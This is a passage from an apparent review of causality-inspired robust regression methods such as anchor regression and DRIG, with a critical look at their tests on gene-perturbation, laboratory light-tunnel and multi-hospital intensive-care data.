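To apply the method to data, one first estimates the seen directions from the differences in the predictors' second moments between environments. Sampling error makes these differences nonzero in every direction, so one has to either know how many directions shifted or ignore small differences. One then fits anchor regression or DRIG with an unlimited penalty and estimates $\beta_S$ by the part of the coefficients in the seen directions. The last step is to minimise the sample version of $W(b)$, which is a convex problem. Kostin and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the minimax fit as the sample grows, provided that the earlier estimates are consistent.

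Expanding the square in the new penalty gives two familiar penalties. The first, $\gamma'\lVert U^\top b\rVert_2^2$, is a ridge penalty restricted to the unseen directions. The second, $2\gamma' m\lVert U^\top b\rVert_2$, can set all the coefficients in these directions exactly to zero, much as the lasso does for single coefficients. Once all the coefficients in the unseen directions are zero, the fit no longer depends on $\gamma'$ or $C$.

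Kostin and colleagues first checked the estimator in simulations with 15 predictors and seven environments, whose averages shifted in six directions. When the test shifts stayed within these directions, the risks of anchor regression and the new estimator levelled off as the shifts grew, while the risk of OLS kept rising. When the test shifts also included two new directions, all risks rose linearly, but much more steeply for OLS and anchor regression than for the new estimator, whose risk stayed close to the theoretical minimum. The simulations used the least favourable causal coefficients that fit the training data and gave the estimator the correct $\gamma'$, so they confirm the worst-case theory and are not meant to represent a typical dataset.

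### The gene-expression experiment

The real data come from a single-cell experiment in which researchers suppressed one gene at a time. After preprocessing, the data covered 162,751 cells and 622 genes. Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that were active in all the untreated cells. Each served once as the outcome, with the three genes most strongly associated with it as predictors.

Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictors was suppressed. There were 84 training sets across the three choices of suppressed predictor. The test cells came from the same intervention, from interventions on the other two predictors, or from a mixture, so that 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them had shifted in a direction absent from the training set. Kostin and colleagues varied the strength of the shift by using between 10% and 90% of the cells from each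 intervention, starting with those in which the suppressed gene was closest to its average in untreated cells.

| Share of test cells with unseen shifts | Result, averaged over the 84 training sets |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest error |
| 33%, 67% and 100% | Anchor regression and DRIG did worse than OLS; the new estimator did better than all three, by a margin that grew with the share |

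The paper plots the errors as curves, on a scale marked from 0.1 to 0.5, without a table of exact values. In the tests with unseen shifts, the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably as the shifts became stronger, while the new estimator's error stayed fairly stable. The correlated example above suggests one reason anchor regression and DRIG could do worse than OLS, though the paper does not test this explanation.

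The comparison used a strength of 50 for anchor regression, DRIG and the new estimator. For the first two, this strength multiplies the average training shift, but for the new estimator it applies equally to every direction, because Kostin and colleagues set the matrix of possible test shifts to the identity. They also set $m = 1$. With such a large strength, the estimator probably gave the unseen directions coefficients at or near zero. A regression that leaves out the predictors that never shifted might have done about as well, but the experiment did not include one. The results therefore show that ignoring unseen directions can help on real data, but give less evidence about intermediate values of $\gamma'$.

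### What the user has to supply

The user must choose $\gamma$, $\gamma'$, the unseen directions $U$ and the bound $C$. Measurements of the predictors in the new environment can help with the first three, even before outcomes are known, because they show how far and in which directions the predictors have moved. They do not help with $C$, which limits the size of causal coefficients that cannot be determined from the data.

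The next table shows how the coefficient of $X_2$ in the two-predictor example depends on these choices. The bounds $m = 0$, 1, 2 and 4 correspond to $C = 1$, 1.41, 2.24 and 4.12.

| $\gamma'$ | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient reaches zero at $\gamma' = 2/m$, so a cautious user who sets a high bound will drop $X_2$ even if only a small shift is possible. A bound that is too low keeps more of the association but understates the worst-case risk. The bound also depends on the units of the predictors, so one should put them on a common scale first.

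Dropping $X_2$ is not always better than OLS in practice, even after a large shift. With a coefficient of zero, the excess risk from the second direction is $4 + \gamma'\beta_2^2$, and with the OLS coefficient it is $\gamma'(2-\beta_2)^2$. Zero is better only if

$$\beta_2 < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma' > \frac{1}{1-\beta_2}.$$

More than half of the OLS coefficient must therefore come from confounding. If $\beta_2$ is 1.5, OLS is better for every size of shift. The minimax fit still drops $X_2$ because the bound on $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ doesn't restrict the sign of $\beta_2$, and a negative $\beta_2$ is the worst case for a positive coefficient.

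Knowing the sign of the effect would change the answer. If $\beta_2$ must lie between 0 and 2, the best coefficient for $\gamma' \ge 1$ is 1, the middle of the range, and the worst-case risk rises by 1 per unit of $\gamma'$ instead of 4. The formula of Kostin and colleagues does not use this knowledge, but a doctor may well be sure that a treatment doesn't harm patients.

The choice of $U$ matters too, because a direction that never shifted in the training data may not shift in the new environment either. *Boosted Control Functions* (2023) studies a model in which certain combinations of predictors have the same distribution in all permitted environments. Its prediction function adds the predictive information in these combinations to the causal function. The minimax fit likewise keeps directions that never shifted if the user leaves them out of $U$. Including them all in $U$ would discard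 this information to protect against shifts that may not occur.

### Ways to narrow the set of models

The most direct remedy is an experiment that shifts $X_2$. Kostin and colleagues suggest that their worst-case calculation could help choose such experiments. One would first find the model parameters that fit the training data but are least favourable to a given predictor, such as OLS, and then use them to choose the intervention that minimises the predictor's worst-case risk under the next unseen shift.

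Causal knowledge can also rule out some of the models. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) calculates the worst performance a classifier could have, given the training data and a causal diagram showing which mechanisms may differ between environments. This requires knowing the diagram in advance, whereas Kostin and colleagues instead use limits on the shifts and coefficients.

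Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, try to recover the causal function from a single environment. They assume that the outcome is this function of the predictors plus noise that is independent of the function's value. The mean squared error of the causal function is then the same at every predicted value. One can check this property by reweighting the training cases according to their predicted values, and the method penalises departures from it. To identify the causal function, they also assume that no function with this property has predictions correlated with the noise.

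These assumptions can replace observed shifts, but hidden confounding can violate them. In the two-predictor example, the prediction and the error of the causal coefficients both contain $H_1$ and are correlated for any $\beta_2$ between 0 and 2. Yang and colleagues also show that if the predictors and outcome are jointly normal, the OLS error is independent of the predictors. OLS then has zero penalty and the lowest risk, so the method returns OLS at any penalty strength.

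A few outcomes from the new environment may be more useful than any of these assumptions. If $X_2$ rises by 2 and $X_1$ doesn't shift, the average outcome rises by 4 when $\beta_2 = 2$ and stays the same when $\beta_2 = 0$. The outcome has a standard deviation of 3, so the average over 20 new cases has a standard error of only 0.67. The 2026 paper by Kostin and colleagues on choosing between candidate models adds that once such outcomes are available, guarding against the worst possible environment can make predictions worse in the actual one.

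## Tests on gene-perturbation and laboratory data

Most real datasets contain only a few environments, so researchers often compare methods on just a handful of test periods or hospitals. Experiments that silence one gene at a time can provide hundreds of environments. Each silenced gene defines an environment, untreated cells serve as the reference, and researchers can hold out most of the environments for testing. Two studies used the same gene-silencing experiment to compare penalised regression with OLS, and their main results seem to contradict each other.

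### From a genome-wide experiment to a regression

In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) silenced genes across millions of human cells and measured the activity of many genes in each cell. The prediction studies use the data on RPE1 cells, a cell line from the human retina. The control cells received a guide molecule that targets no gene. Kostin and colleagues used the same data for their experiment on unseen directions.

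Both studies keep ten highly active genes and predict the activity of one from the other nine. *Causality-oriented robustness* explains why this gene was chosen as the outcome. Its activity varied more in every perturbed environment than in the control cells, and silencing it barely raised the variance of the other nine. This suggests that it affects none of them, so its own shifts wouldn't spread to the predictors. Yang and colleagues, who reran the experiment in 2026, identify the gene as EIF1.

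The test environments in that experiment silence genes outside the ten. These genes are hidden variables in the regression, and silencing one can shift several predictors and the outcome at once. The causal coefficients are therefore not guaranteed to have constant risk here, and in both studies the new shifts may not resemble those in training.

### The fifty hardest environments

The training data in *Causality-oriented robustness* consist of 11,485 control cells and one perturbed environment for each of the ten genes. Each perturbed environment has 101 to 552 cells in Yang and colleagues' version of the data. In one of them, the silenced gene is the outcome gene itself. From the hundreds of remaining environments, the study selected the 50 in which OLS fitted to the control cells had the largest error.

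In these environments, DRIG's errors fell as $\gamma$ rose, most clearly the largest error but also the other plotted quantiles. Anchor regression showed the same pattern with larger worst-case errors, and group DRO did worse than either method did with a positive penalty. DRIG also had a lower error than the other two methods in most individual environments. The study attributes DRIG's lead over anchor regression to changes in variance, which only DRIG uses.

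Most of the gain came at small values of $\gamma$, and the worst-case error changed little once $\gamma$ exceeded about 5. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) reports similar behaviour for a nonlinear method with the same ten genes. An analyst who expects large shifts may therefore not need to choose $\gamma$ very precisely.

*Causality-oriented robustness* plots the error against $\gamma$ for several specific interventions. As $\gamma$ increases, the error falls steadily in some environments, falls and then rises in others, and rises from the start in a third group. In that third group, OLS on the control cells did better than any penalised fit. The paper concludes that these environments were probably close to the control cells.

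A small sample of outcomes from the test environments improved predictions more than any fixed penalty did. The study pooled the 50 environments into a single target and gave DRIG-A and DRIG-A+ some cells with known outcomes. Both then beat every method that used only training data. DRIG-A+ also beat OLS fitted to the same small sample, though its lead shrank as the sample grew.

### All 417 environments

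Berarducci and colleagues tested their causal regularisation on every available environment. They trained on the same 11,485 control cells and on a second environment of 1,120 cells, which pooled the results of silencing four of the nine predictor genes. This left 417 environments for testing.

With the full training sample, OLS had a lower error than the penalised fit in 314 of the 417 test environments (75.3%). Most differences were small, but the penalised fit had larger gains in a minority of environments. When Berarducci and colleagues reduced the training data to 100 cells per environment, the penalised fit had the lower error in 322 environments (77%). Some of its largest gains came where OLS had extreme errors.

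The two studies differ in nearly every part of the design:

| | *Causality-oriented robustness* | Berarducci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed training data | Ten environments, including one that silences the outcome | One pool of four predictor genes |
| Test environments | The 50 hardest for OLS on control cells | All 417 |
| Main measure | Size of the errors, especially the largest | Share of environments each method wins |
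| Baseline | OLS on control cells, and pooled OLS | OLS with equal weight on both training environments |
| Choice of $\gamma$ | Several fixed values compared | Cross-validation on the training data |

### How both results can be true

The hardest 50 environments are only 12% of the 417, so a method could win in all of them and still lose in the other 88%. The gene example from the earlier sections shows that this can actually happen. The table gives average risks calculated from the model when new environments shift $X$ by a normal random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, so that they shift as much on average as the training batches did.

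| New environments | OLS, unshifted data | Pooled OLS | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| The 12% hardest for OLS on unshifted data | 7.09 | 5.04 | 4.35 |

Pooled OLS has lower risk than the penalised fit in 86% of these environments, but the penalised fit has lower risk in all of the hardest 12%.

Selecting test environments by the error of OLS also favours its competitors, since some environments will be chosen partly because the particular OLS fit happened to do badly there. Selecting them by how far their predictors have shifted, without looking at the outcomes, would be fairer and would match what analysts can observe before they predict.

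The OLS baselines also differ. Only 9% of the cells in Berarducci and colleagues' training data are perturbed, but their OLS gives the perturbed environment half the weight. It therefore already protects against a shift half as large, in second moments, as the one in the perturbed pool. OLS on control cells alone lacks this protection and is easier to beat. In the other study, perturbed cells make up about 14% of the training data by Yang and colleagues' count, so a pooled fit that weights all cells equally would be fairly close to the control-cell fit.

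Berarducci and colleagues attribute the full-sample result to the many test environments that resembled the training data. Of the 198 environments they placed inside the protected set for the chosen penalty, 121 also fell within the smaller set that OLS already protects. This fits the theory, but OLS won in 314 environments, so at least 116 of its wins came from outside both sets. These wins don't contradict the explanation, because an environment can fall outside due to a single direction that hardly affects the predictions. But they show that the classification is a poor guide to which method will win.

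The way they chose $\gamma$ probably contributed. Their cross-validation minimises the penalty term in held-out training data, not the prediction error. Like Kania and Wit's similar criterion, it favours a strong penalty when data are plentiful, even if future shifts are small. It selected $\gamma = 1.93$ with the full sample and only 0.28 with 100 cells per environment, so the two comparisons differ in penalty strength as well as sample size.

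The rerun by Yang and colleagues uses the same rule to select 50 hard test environments, so it doesn't settle the matter. They varied the number of perturbed training environments from one to ten and repeated each setting with 20 random subsamples. DRIG combined with their own penalty had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. However, they tuned each method using its error in the test environments, which they describe as "not a deployable tuning procedure".

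### Does a small sample favour the penalty?

Berarducci and colleagues suggest that OLS suffers from sampling error with only 100 cells per environment, and that the penalty helps by using information about how the environments differ. This explanation is surprising because those differences also have to be estimated from the same 200 cells. The researchers themselves note that a stronger penalty can increase sampling variability, especially when the environments differ little.

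Rewriting the estimator shows how much precision the penalty costs. Let $v$ be one of the directions (eigenvectors) that the method obtains from the difference between the predictors' second-moment matrices. Write $G_+, Z_+$ for the moments of the environment that varies more in this direction and $G_-, Z_-$ for those of the other. If the difference matrix is invertible, the penalised coefficients satisfy

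$$\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,v^\top(G_+b - Z_+) + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,v^\top(G_-b - Z_-) = 0$$

for every such direction. OLS has weights of one half and one half. With $\gamma = 0.28$ the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, which is a mild reweighting of the data. With $\gamma = 1.93$ they are about 1.46 and $-0.46$, so the fit extrapolates beyond the more variable environment.

Now suppose that there is one predictor, with a mean square of 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, and that both environments have the same true coefficient, the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ cases. With weight $w = (1+\gamma)/2$ on the more variable environment, the variance of the estimated coefficient is approximately

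$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{2w^2 + (1-w)^2}{(1+w)^2}.$$

The variance is smallest at $w = 1/2$, the OLS weight. It is 6% higher with $\gamma = 0.28$ and 2.2 times as high with $\gamma = 1.93$. The penalty could improve precision only if the more variable environment also had less noisy outcomes, and nothing in the reported results suggests that it did.

Sampling error in OLS alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal. A better explanation may be that the penalty was weak. By the condition derived earlier for shifts that are a multiple of the training shift, a penalty of 0.28 on Berarducci and colleagues' scale outperforms OLS once a new shift exceeds about 1.1 times the average training shift. For a penalty of 1.93, the threshold is between 1.5 and 2 times the average. The weak penalty should therefore outperform OLS in more environments, and it loses little precision. If this is right,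 $\gamma = 0.28$ would also have done better than 1.93 with the full sample, a comparison that Berarducci and colleagues don't report.

Chance is another possible explanation. They report a single selected penalty and a single count for the small sample, which suggests that they drew only one subsample. If so, all 417 comparisons involve the same two coefficient vectors, and one unlucky draw could make OLS lose in hundreds of environments. Repeating the subsampling many times, with $\gamma$ both fixed and reselected, would separate the effects of sample size, penalty strength and chance. Without those repetitions, the 77% is weak evidence that penalties generally help in small samples.

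### The light tunnel

Berarducci and colleagues also tested whether their method finds the causes of an outcome, using data from the causal chamber, a laboratory device with a known causal graph. Its light tunnel contains an adjustable light source, several sensors, small LEDs and two polarisers. The outcome was the infrared intensity at the second sensor, which has five direct causes: the red, green and blue settings of the light source and the brightness of the two LEDs nearest the sensor. Another 12 measured variables are not direct causes.

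The data contain 53 environments with 1,000 measurements each, and each pair of environments served as a separate training set, giving 1,378 experiments. Berarducci and colleagues represented each of the 17 variables by three spline terms to allow for curved relations. They counted a variable as a detected cause if a test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that its three coefficients were all zero.

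Cross-validation chose no penalty for 521 pairs, which makes the method the same as OLS. The table shows the average results for the other 857 pairs. The last row is calculated from the reported share of non-causes that each method correctly left out.

| | OLS | Causal regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of direct causes detected | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Share of non-causes correctly left out | 0.641 | 0.681 |
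| Share of detected variables that are causes | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| Direct causes detected, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Non-causes wrongly detected, out of 12 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

The penalty removed about one false cause in every two experiments and lost almost no true ones. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-12}$ for the improvement on non-causes. This overstates the certainty because each environment belongs to 52 of the 1,378 pairs, so the experiments are not independent. A penalty that increases the standard errors makes every test less likely to reject, so fewer false detections don't necessarily mean more accurate coefficients.

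Both methods recovered the causes rather poorly. They wrongly detected around four of the 12 non-causes on average, whereas a valid test at the 5% level would wrongly detect 0.6. The outcome affects none of the other variables, so with a correct model and no hidden confounding, even OLS would give the non-causes coefficients near zero. The many false detections suggest that the spline model misses part of the physics or that the standard errors are too small. More data from different environments might not correct either problem.

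Berarducci and colleagues report only which variables the methods detected, so the experiment doesn't test prediction. Each pair of training environments left 51 others on which they could have compared prediction errors.

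## Tests on intensive-care data from many hospitals

Each environment in the gene experiments differs from the control cells by one silenced gene, whereas hospitals differ in patients, treatments, equipment and record-keeping all at once, and nobody controls these differences. The largest test of anchor regression on medical data is the intensive-care study by Londschien and colleagues, the source of the earlier vasopressor example.

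### Nine databases and four outcomes

The study by Londschien and colleagues covers about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. They used six databases as core sources and set aside three that they expected to be the most dissimilar.

| Database | Origin | Patients | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 hospitals across the US | 188,257 | Core |
| MIMIC-IV | One Boston hospital, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | Core |
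| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | Core |
| MIMIC-III (older part) | The same Boston hospital, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | Core |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 21,403 | Core |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 19,993 | Core |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 22,969 | Set aside |
| PICdb | A children's hospital in China | 12,565 | Set aside |
| Zigong | A Chinese hospital, suspected infections only | 2,583 | Set aside |

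Each of the six core databases served once as the new environment for models trained on the other five. Models tested on the three dissimilar databases were trained on all six core databases.

Two of the four tasks predict a number, either the logarithm of blood lactate 4 hours ahead or that of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The other two predict whether a patient will develop circulatory failure within 8 hours or acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The 100 to 200 predictors summarise each patient's recent measurements and treatments, for example by their latest value, average and trend. They also record how often staff took each measurement, which depends on both hospital policy and the patient's condition.

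### Linear and boosted versions

The linear models use the database as the anchor and add an elastic net penalty, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. At $\gamma = 1$ the fit is therefore pooled OLS with this penalty.

They also introduce a nonlinear version, anchor boosting. Ordinary gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous trees. Anchor boosting adds $\gamma - 1$ times the average error in a patient's database to that patient's own error before fitting the next tree. With $\gamma = 4$, an error of 0.5 in a database with an average error of 0.2 becomes $0.5 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.1$. The algorithm then sets each branch's predicted value to minimise the penalised error. Without this step, it diverged for $\gamma \ge 50$.

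For yes-or-no outcomes, anchor boosting uses the score residuals of Kook and colleagues. The worst-case guarantee for linear anchor regression doesn't extend to the trees, but trees predict constant values outside the range of the training data, which keeps them from making extreme predictions in an unusual hospital.

### Gains by database

The table shows the approximate improvements over $\gamma = 1$ for kidney-related outcomes. For acute kidney injury, the measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the few patients who develop the condition above the others.

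| Model and outcome | Databases | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, creatinine | SICdb, Zigong, PICdb | 1% to 3% lower squared error |
| Linear, creatinine | eICU, MIMIC-III | Slight |
| Boosted, creatinine | eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III, NWICU | About 1% lower squared error |
| Boosted, creatinine | PICdb | About 3% lower squared error |
| Boosted, kidney injury | Several databases | About 1% larger area |
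| Boosted, kidney injury | PICdb | About 4% larger area |

For lactate and circulatory failure, a penalty also helped in some databases, often the ones set aside. These figures come from curves of the error in the new database for many values of $\gamma$, so they show what a well-chosen penalty could achieve. A hospital that has to choose $\gamma$ in advance may gain less.

### What a small gain is worth in patients

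Londschien and colleagues argue that even a 1% reduction in error can be substantial. They ask how many patients from the new hospital a purely local model would need to match the outside model. They trained local models on random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients, repeated this 20 times, and compared the median error with the outside model's.

The best penalty roughly doubled the number of patients needed to match the linear creatinine model in eICU, SICdb and Zigong. Anchor boosting had a similar effect in MIMIC-III. In PICdb, where the percentage gains were largest, the number rose relatively little and stayed below 100.

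A simple learning curve shows how this can happen. Suppose a local model trained on $n$ patients has an error of $0.100 + 2/n$. An outside model with an error of 0.102 then performs as well as a local model trained on 1,000 patients. Lowering the outside model's error by 1%, to 0.101, raises that number to 2,000. An outside model with an error of 0.120 performs only as well as a local model trained on 100 patients, and lowering its error by 3% raises that number to just 122.

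Londschien and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps most in the databases that differ most from the training data. PICdb, the most dissimilar database by their measure, supports this when gains are measured as percentages. The support is less clear when gains are measured in patients, because PICdb gains relatively little on that scale. For a hospital like PICdb's, collecting data from 100 patients would be more useful than finding the best $\gamma$.

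### Choosing the penalty in practice

Londschien and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, leaving out one training database at a time and minimising the average error on the databases left out. The chosen value was typically between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones.

A short calculation suggests why the values are so low. Suppose the averages of six databases are independent draws from the same distribution with variance $s^2$, and five of the databases are used for training. On average, the squared distance to the mean of those five is $0.8\,s^2$ for each of them and $1.2\,s^2$ for the sixth. The sixth database's squared shift is therefore only 1.5 times that of a typical training database, so the appropriate $\gamma$ is about 1.5. Cross-validation tunes the model for another database of the same kind, however different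 the actual target is.

The average log creatinine is between 0.12 and 0.27 in the core databases but $-0.38$ among the children in PICdb. The squared difference between PICdb and the core average is about 100 times the average squared difference among the core databases. Current creatinine is one of the predictors and should account for much of this gap, but the comparison shows that a new hospital can fall far outside the range that cross-validation covers.

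One could instead pick the $\gamma$ with the lowest error in the worst left-out database, which seems closer to the aim of anchor regression. But as with group DRO, the worst database may just be the noisiest. For example, log lactate has 2.5 times as much variance in eICU as in SICdb, so even a model that predicted each database's average correctly would have a much larger error in eICU.

Knowing the size of the coming shift isn't enough to choose $\gamma$ either, because the best $\gamma$ also depends on the strength of the elastic-net penalty. When Londschien and colleagues made that penalty ten times as strong, the best $\gamma$ for linear regression fell by a factor of about ten. They saw this for both creatinine and lactate and know of no theory that explains it.

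The one-direction model from earlier doesn't explain it. Suppose the stable coefficient is zero, the unshifted variance is 1, the average training shift adds $\lambda$ to it, and the new shift is $\tau$ times as large. Adding a ridge penalty $\rho$ then lowers the best $\gamma$ from $\tau$ to

$$\tau - \frac{\rho}{\lambda}.$$

The two penalties can partly substitute for each other here, but a tenfold increase in $\rho$ doesn't generally divide the best $\gamma$ by ten. Analysts should tune both together. Londschien and colleagues found no clear interaction of this kind in anchor boosting when they varied the number and depth of the trees.

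### Diagnosis codes as anchors

Diagnosis codes violate the theory's requirement that anchors come from outside the system, because staff usually assign them at the end of a stay, so the patient's course influences them. Londschien and colleagues still tried them as anchors for predicting lactate, along with patient identifiers and a combination of database, ward, admission type, insurance and year.

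With every choice of anchor, some $\gamma > 1$ lowered the linear model's error in SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. The results for anchor boosting were similar but noisier. The penalty may work with diagnosis codes because it still evens out the average errors of different patient groups, even though we can no longer tell from the theorem which shifts this protects against.

Patient identifiers define small environments, with only about eight lactate predictions per patient in the core databases. If every patient contributed eight, the effective penalty could not exceed 8 under Londschien's formula for small environments, however large a $\gamma$ the analyst chose.

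### Use the outside data, refit the model or start afresh

A hospital that has outcomes for some of its own patients can adapt an outside model to them. For linear regression, Londschien and colleagues start from the anchor regression coefficients $b_{\text{source}}$ and minimise

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new hospital}} (y_i - b^\top x_i)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert b - b_{\text{source}}\rVert_2^2,$$

with an additional elastic-net penalty. If there is a single predictor with a mean square of 1 and no elastic net, the solution gives the local OLS coefficient a weight of $n/(n+\alpha)$ and the outside coefficient the rest. With $\alpha = 50$, the two count equally at 50 local cases, and the local coefficient has 90% of the weight at 450.

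For boosted models, the method keeps the structure of the trees and updates only the values they predict. Cross-validation on the local patients sets both $\gamma$ and the strength of the adaptation, so there is no need to guess how different the new hospital is.

The best strategy depends on the number of local patients:

| Local data | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Very few patients | Use the outside model unchanged |
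| A moderate number | Refit the outside model on local patients |
| Many patients | Train on local patients only |

Data from very few local patients are too noisy to improve the model or to choose its settings reliably. Outside data stop being useful once there are many local patients.

The boundaries vary between databases and outcomes. For the five core databases other than SICdb, the outside data were as useful to a boosted model as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. The outside data helped less on SICdb and the three dissimilar databases. On PICdb, they were only as useful as about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine. Some of the upper boundaries are extrapolated beyond the available data. HiRID, for example, has fewer than 12,000 patients for the creatinine task.

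A much larger model doesn't remove the need for local data. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger and colleagues, who also assembled the data for the nine-database study, trained a neural network on 650,000 intensive-care stays. According to Londschien and colleagues, this network likewise performed as well in new hospitals as a model trained on several thousand local patients.

Outside data can lose their value much sooner when analysts pool them with the local data. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in a Dresden hospital with and without 55,832 additional cases from MIMIC-IV. The additional cases stopped helping once there were about 500 local cases for logistic regression, 1,250 for a more flexible additive model and 4,250 for boosted trees. A few hundred local cases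 have little influence in such a mixture, whereas refitting lets the analyst choose how much weight to give the outside data. The study also used only one outside hospital, so its thresholds are not directly comparable with those of Londschien and colleagues.

Bohlen and colleagues also found that a lower oxygen concentration in the inhaled air went with a higher risk of death in the MIMIC-IV models but a lower risk in the Dresden models. The likely reason is that Dresden recorded room air as 21% oxygen for patients who weren't on a ventilator. Heart rate and blood carbon dioxide had similar relations to mortality in both hospitals.

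### A smaller test from eICU to MIMIC-III

Anchor regression did less well in a smaller test from *Causality-oriented robustness*. The task was to predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission. The training data were 784 observations from eICU, with four US regions as environments, and the test data were 67 observations from MIMIC-III. The 31 predictors were 17 clinical and demographic variables and 14 indicators of missing values.

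Neither anchor regression nor group DRO improved on pooled OLS at any strength shown. DRIG improved on it with a suitable $\gamma$, and its largest individual errors were also smaller, even though no region met DRIG's requirement for a reference environment.

Four regions give anchor regression only three independent differences in averages to penalise, and these differences may have been small. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that also used US regions in eICU as environments. Ordinary models already transferred well between the regions, so the study could not show whether special methods help. DRIG can use differences in variances and correlations as well as averages, which is consistent with its better result here.

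Some of those differences may come from record-keeping. The analysis replaced missing values with zero, and a sodium level of zero is very far from the normal value of about 140. If the zeros were added before any rescaling, patients would appear to vary much more in regions with more missing values. DRIG would then partly guard against changes in how often hospitals take measurements, which could still be useful in a new hospital.

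The test set is too small to settle which method is better. With normally distributed errors, a mean squared error estimated from 67 independent observations has a standard error of about 17% of its value. Comparing methods on the same patients is more precise, but the results depend on one small sample from one hospital. The paper also reports errors for a range of penalties but gives no rule for choosing one beforehand.

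### Other methods on hospital data

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five other methods for improving predictions in new hospitals, including V-REx and group DRO. They used neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis from 334,812 stays in four databases. Each database was the test environment for models trained on the other three, which gave 12 comparisons per method.

No method consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for acute kidney injury.

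| Method | AUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| V-REx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

V-REx achieved the largest gain of the whole study in HiRID but did much worse than pooled training in the other three databases. This may be because it is designed to equalise risks across databases whose outcomes are not equally predictable. The share of patients with kidney injury, for example, ranged from 19% to 42%.

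Group DRO was never significantly worse than pooled training and was significantly better in two of the 12 comparisons. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because at the 10% significance level Rockenschaub and colleagues used, a method that made no difference would appear significantly better in about 0.6 comparisons on average by chance.

These results don't contradict the gains from anchor regression, because Rockenschaub and colleagues didn't test it. The two studies also use different measures of performance. If a model overestimates every patient's risk in a new hospital by the same amount, its squared error rises but the area under the ROC curve stays the same. Anchor regression penalises this kind of error during training, and Rockenschaub and colleagues found that pooled models often overestimated risks in new databases. Their comparison might therefore not show some of the benefit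 of anchor regression, though the gains for kidney injury show that anchor boosting can also improve the ranking of patients.

*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports more favourable results for other methods. In a test across institutions in eICU, invariant risk minimisation raised the area under the ROC curve for predicting readmission from 0.513 to 0.583, and the paper's own method reached 0.621. But the base model was barely better than chance, so these gains don't show that the methods would improve a model that already works reasonably well.

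The choice of training hospitals may matter more than the choice of method. In the study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, models trained on pooled data performed roughly as well as the best model trained on a single database, and pooling did not require knowing in advance which database that was. In the journal version, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction* (2024), they add that good performance in a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data.

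*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) examines which measurements staff take and when, a predictor that hospital policy can easily change. Adding these patterns to a model trained on MIMIC-IV improved its predictions of death there, but not in eICU. When the model was trained on eICU's many hospitals instead, the patterns improved predictions both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in MIMIC-IV. They still helped in MIMIC-IV after the researchers cut the eICU training sample to 7,762 patients, so the benefit did not depend on a large sample.
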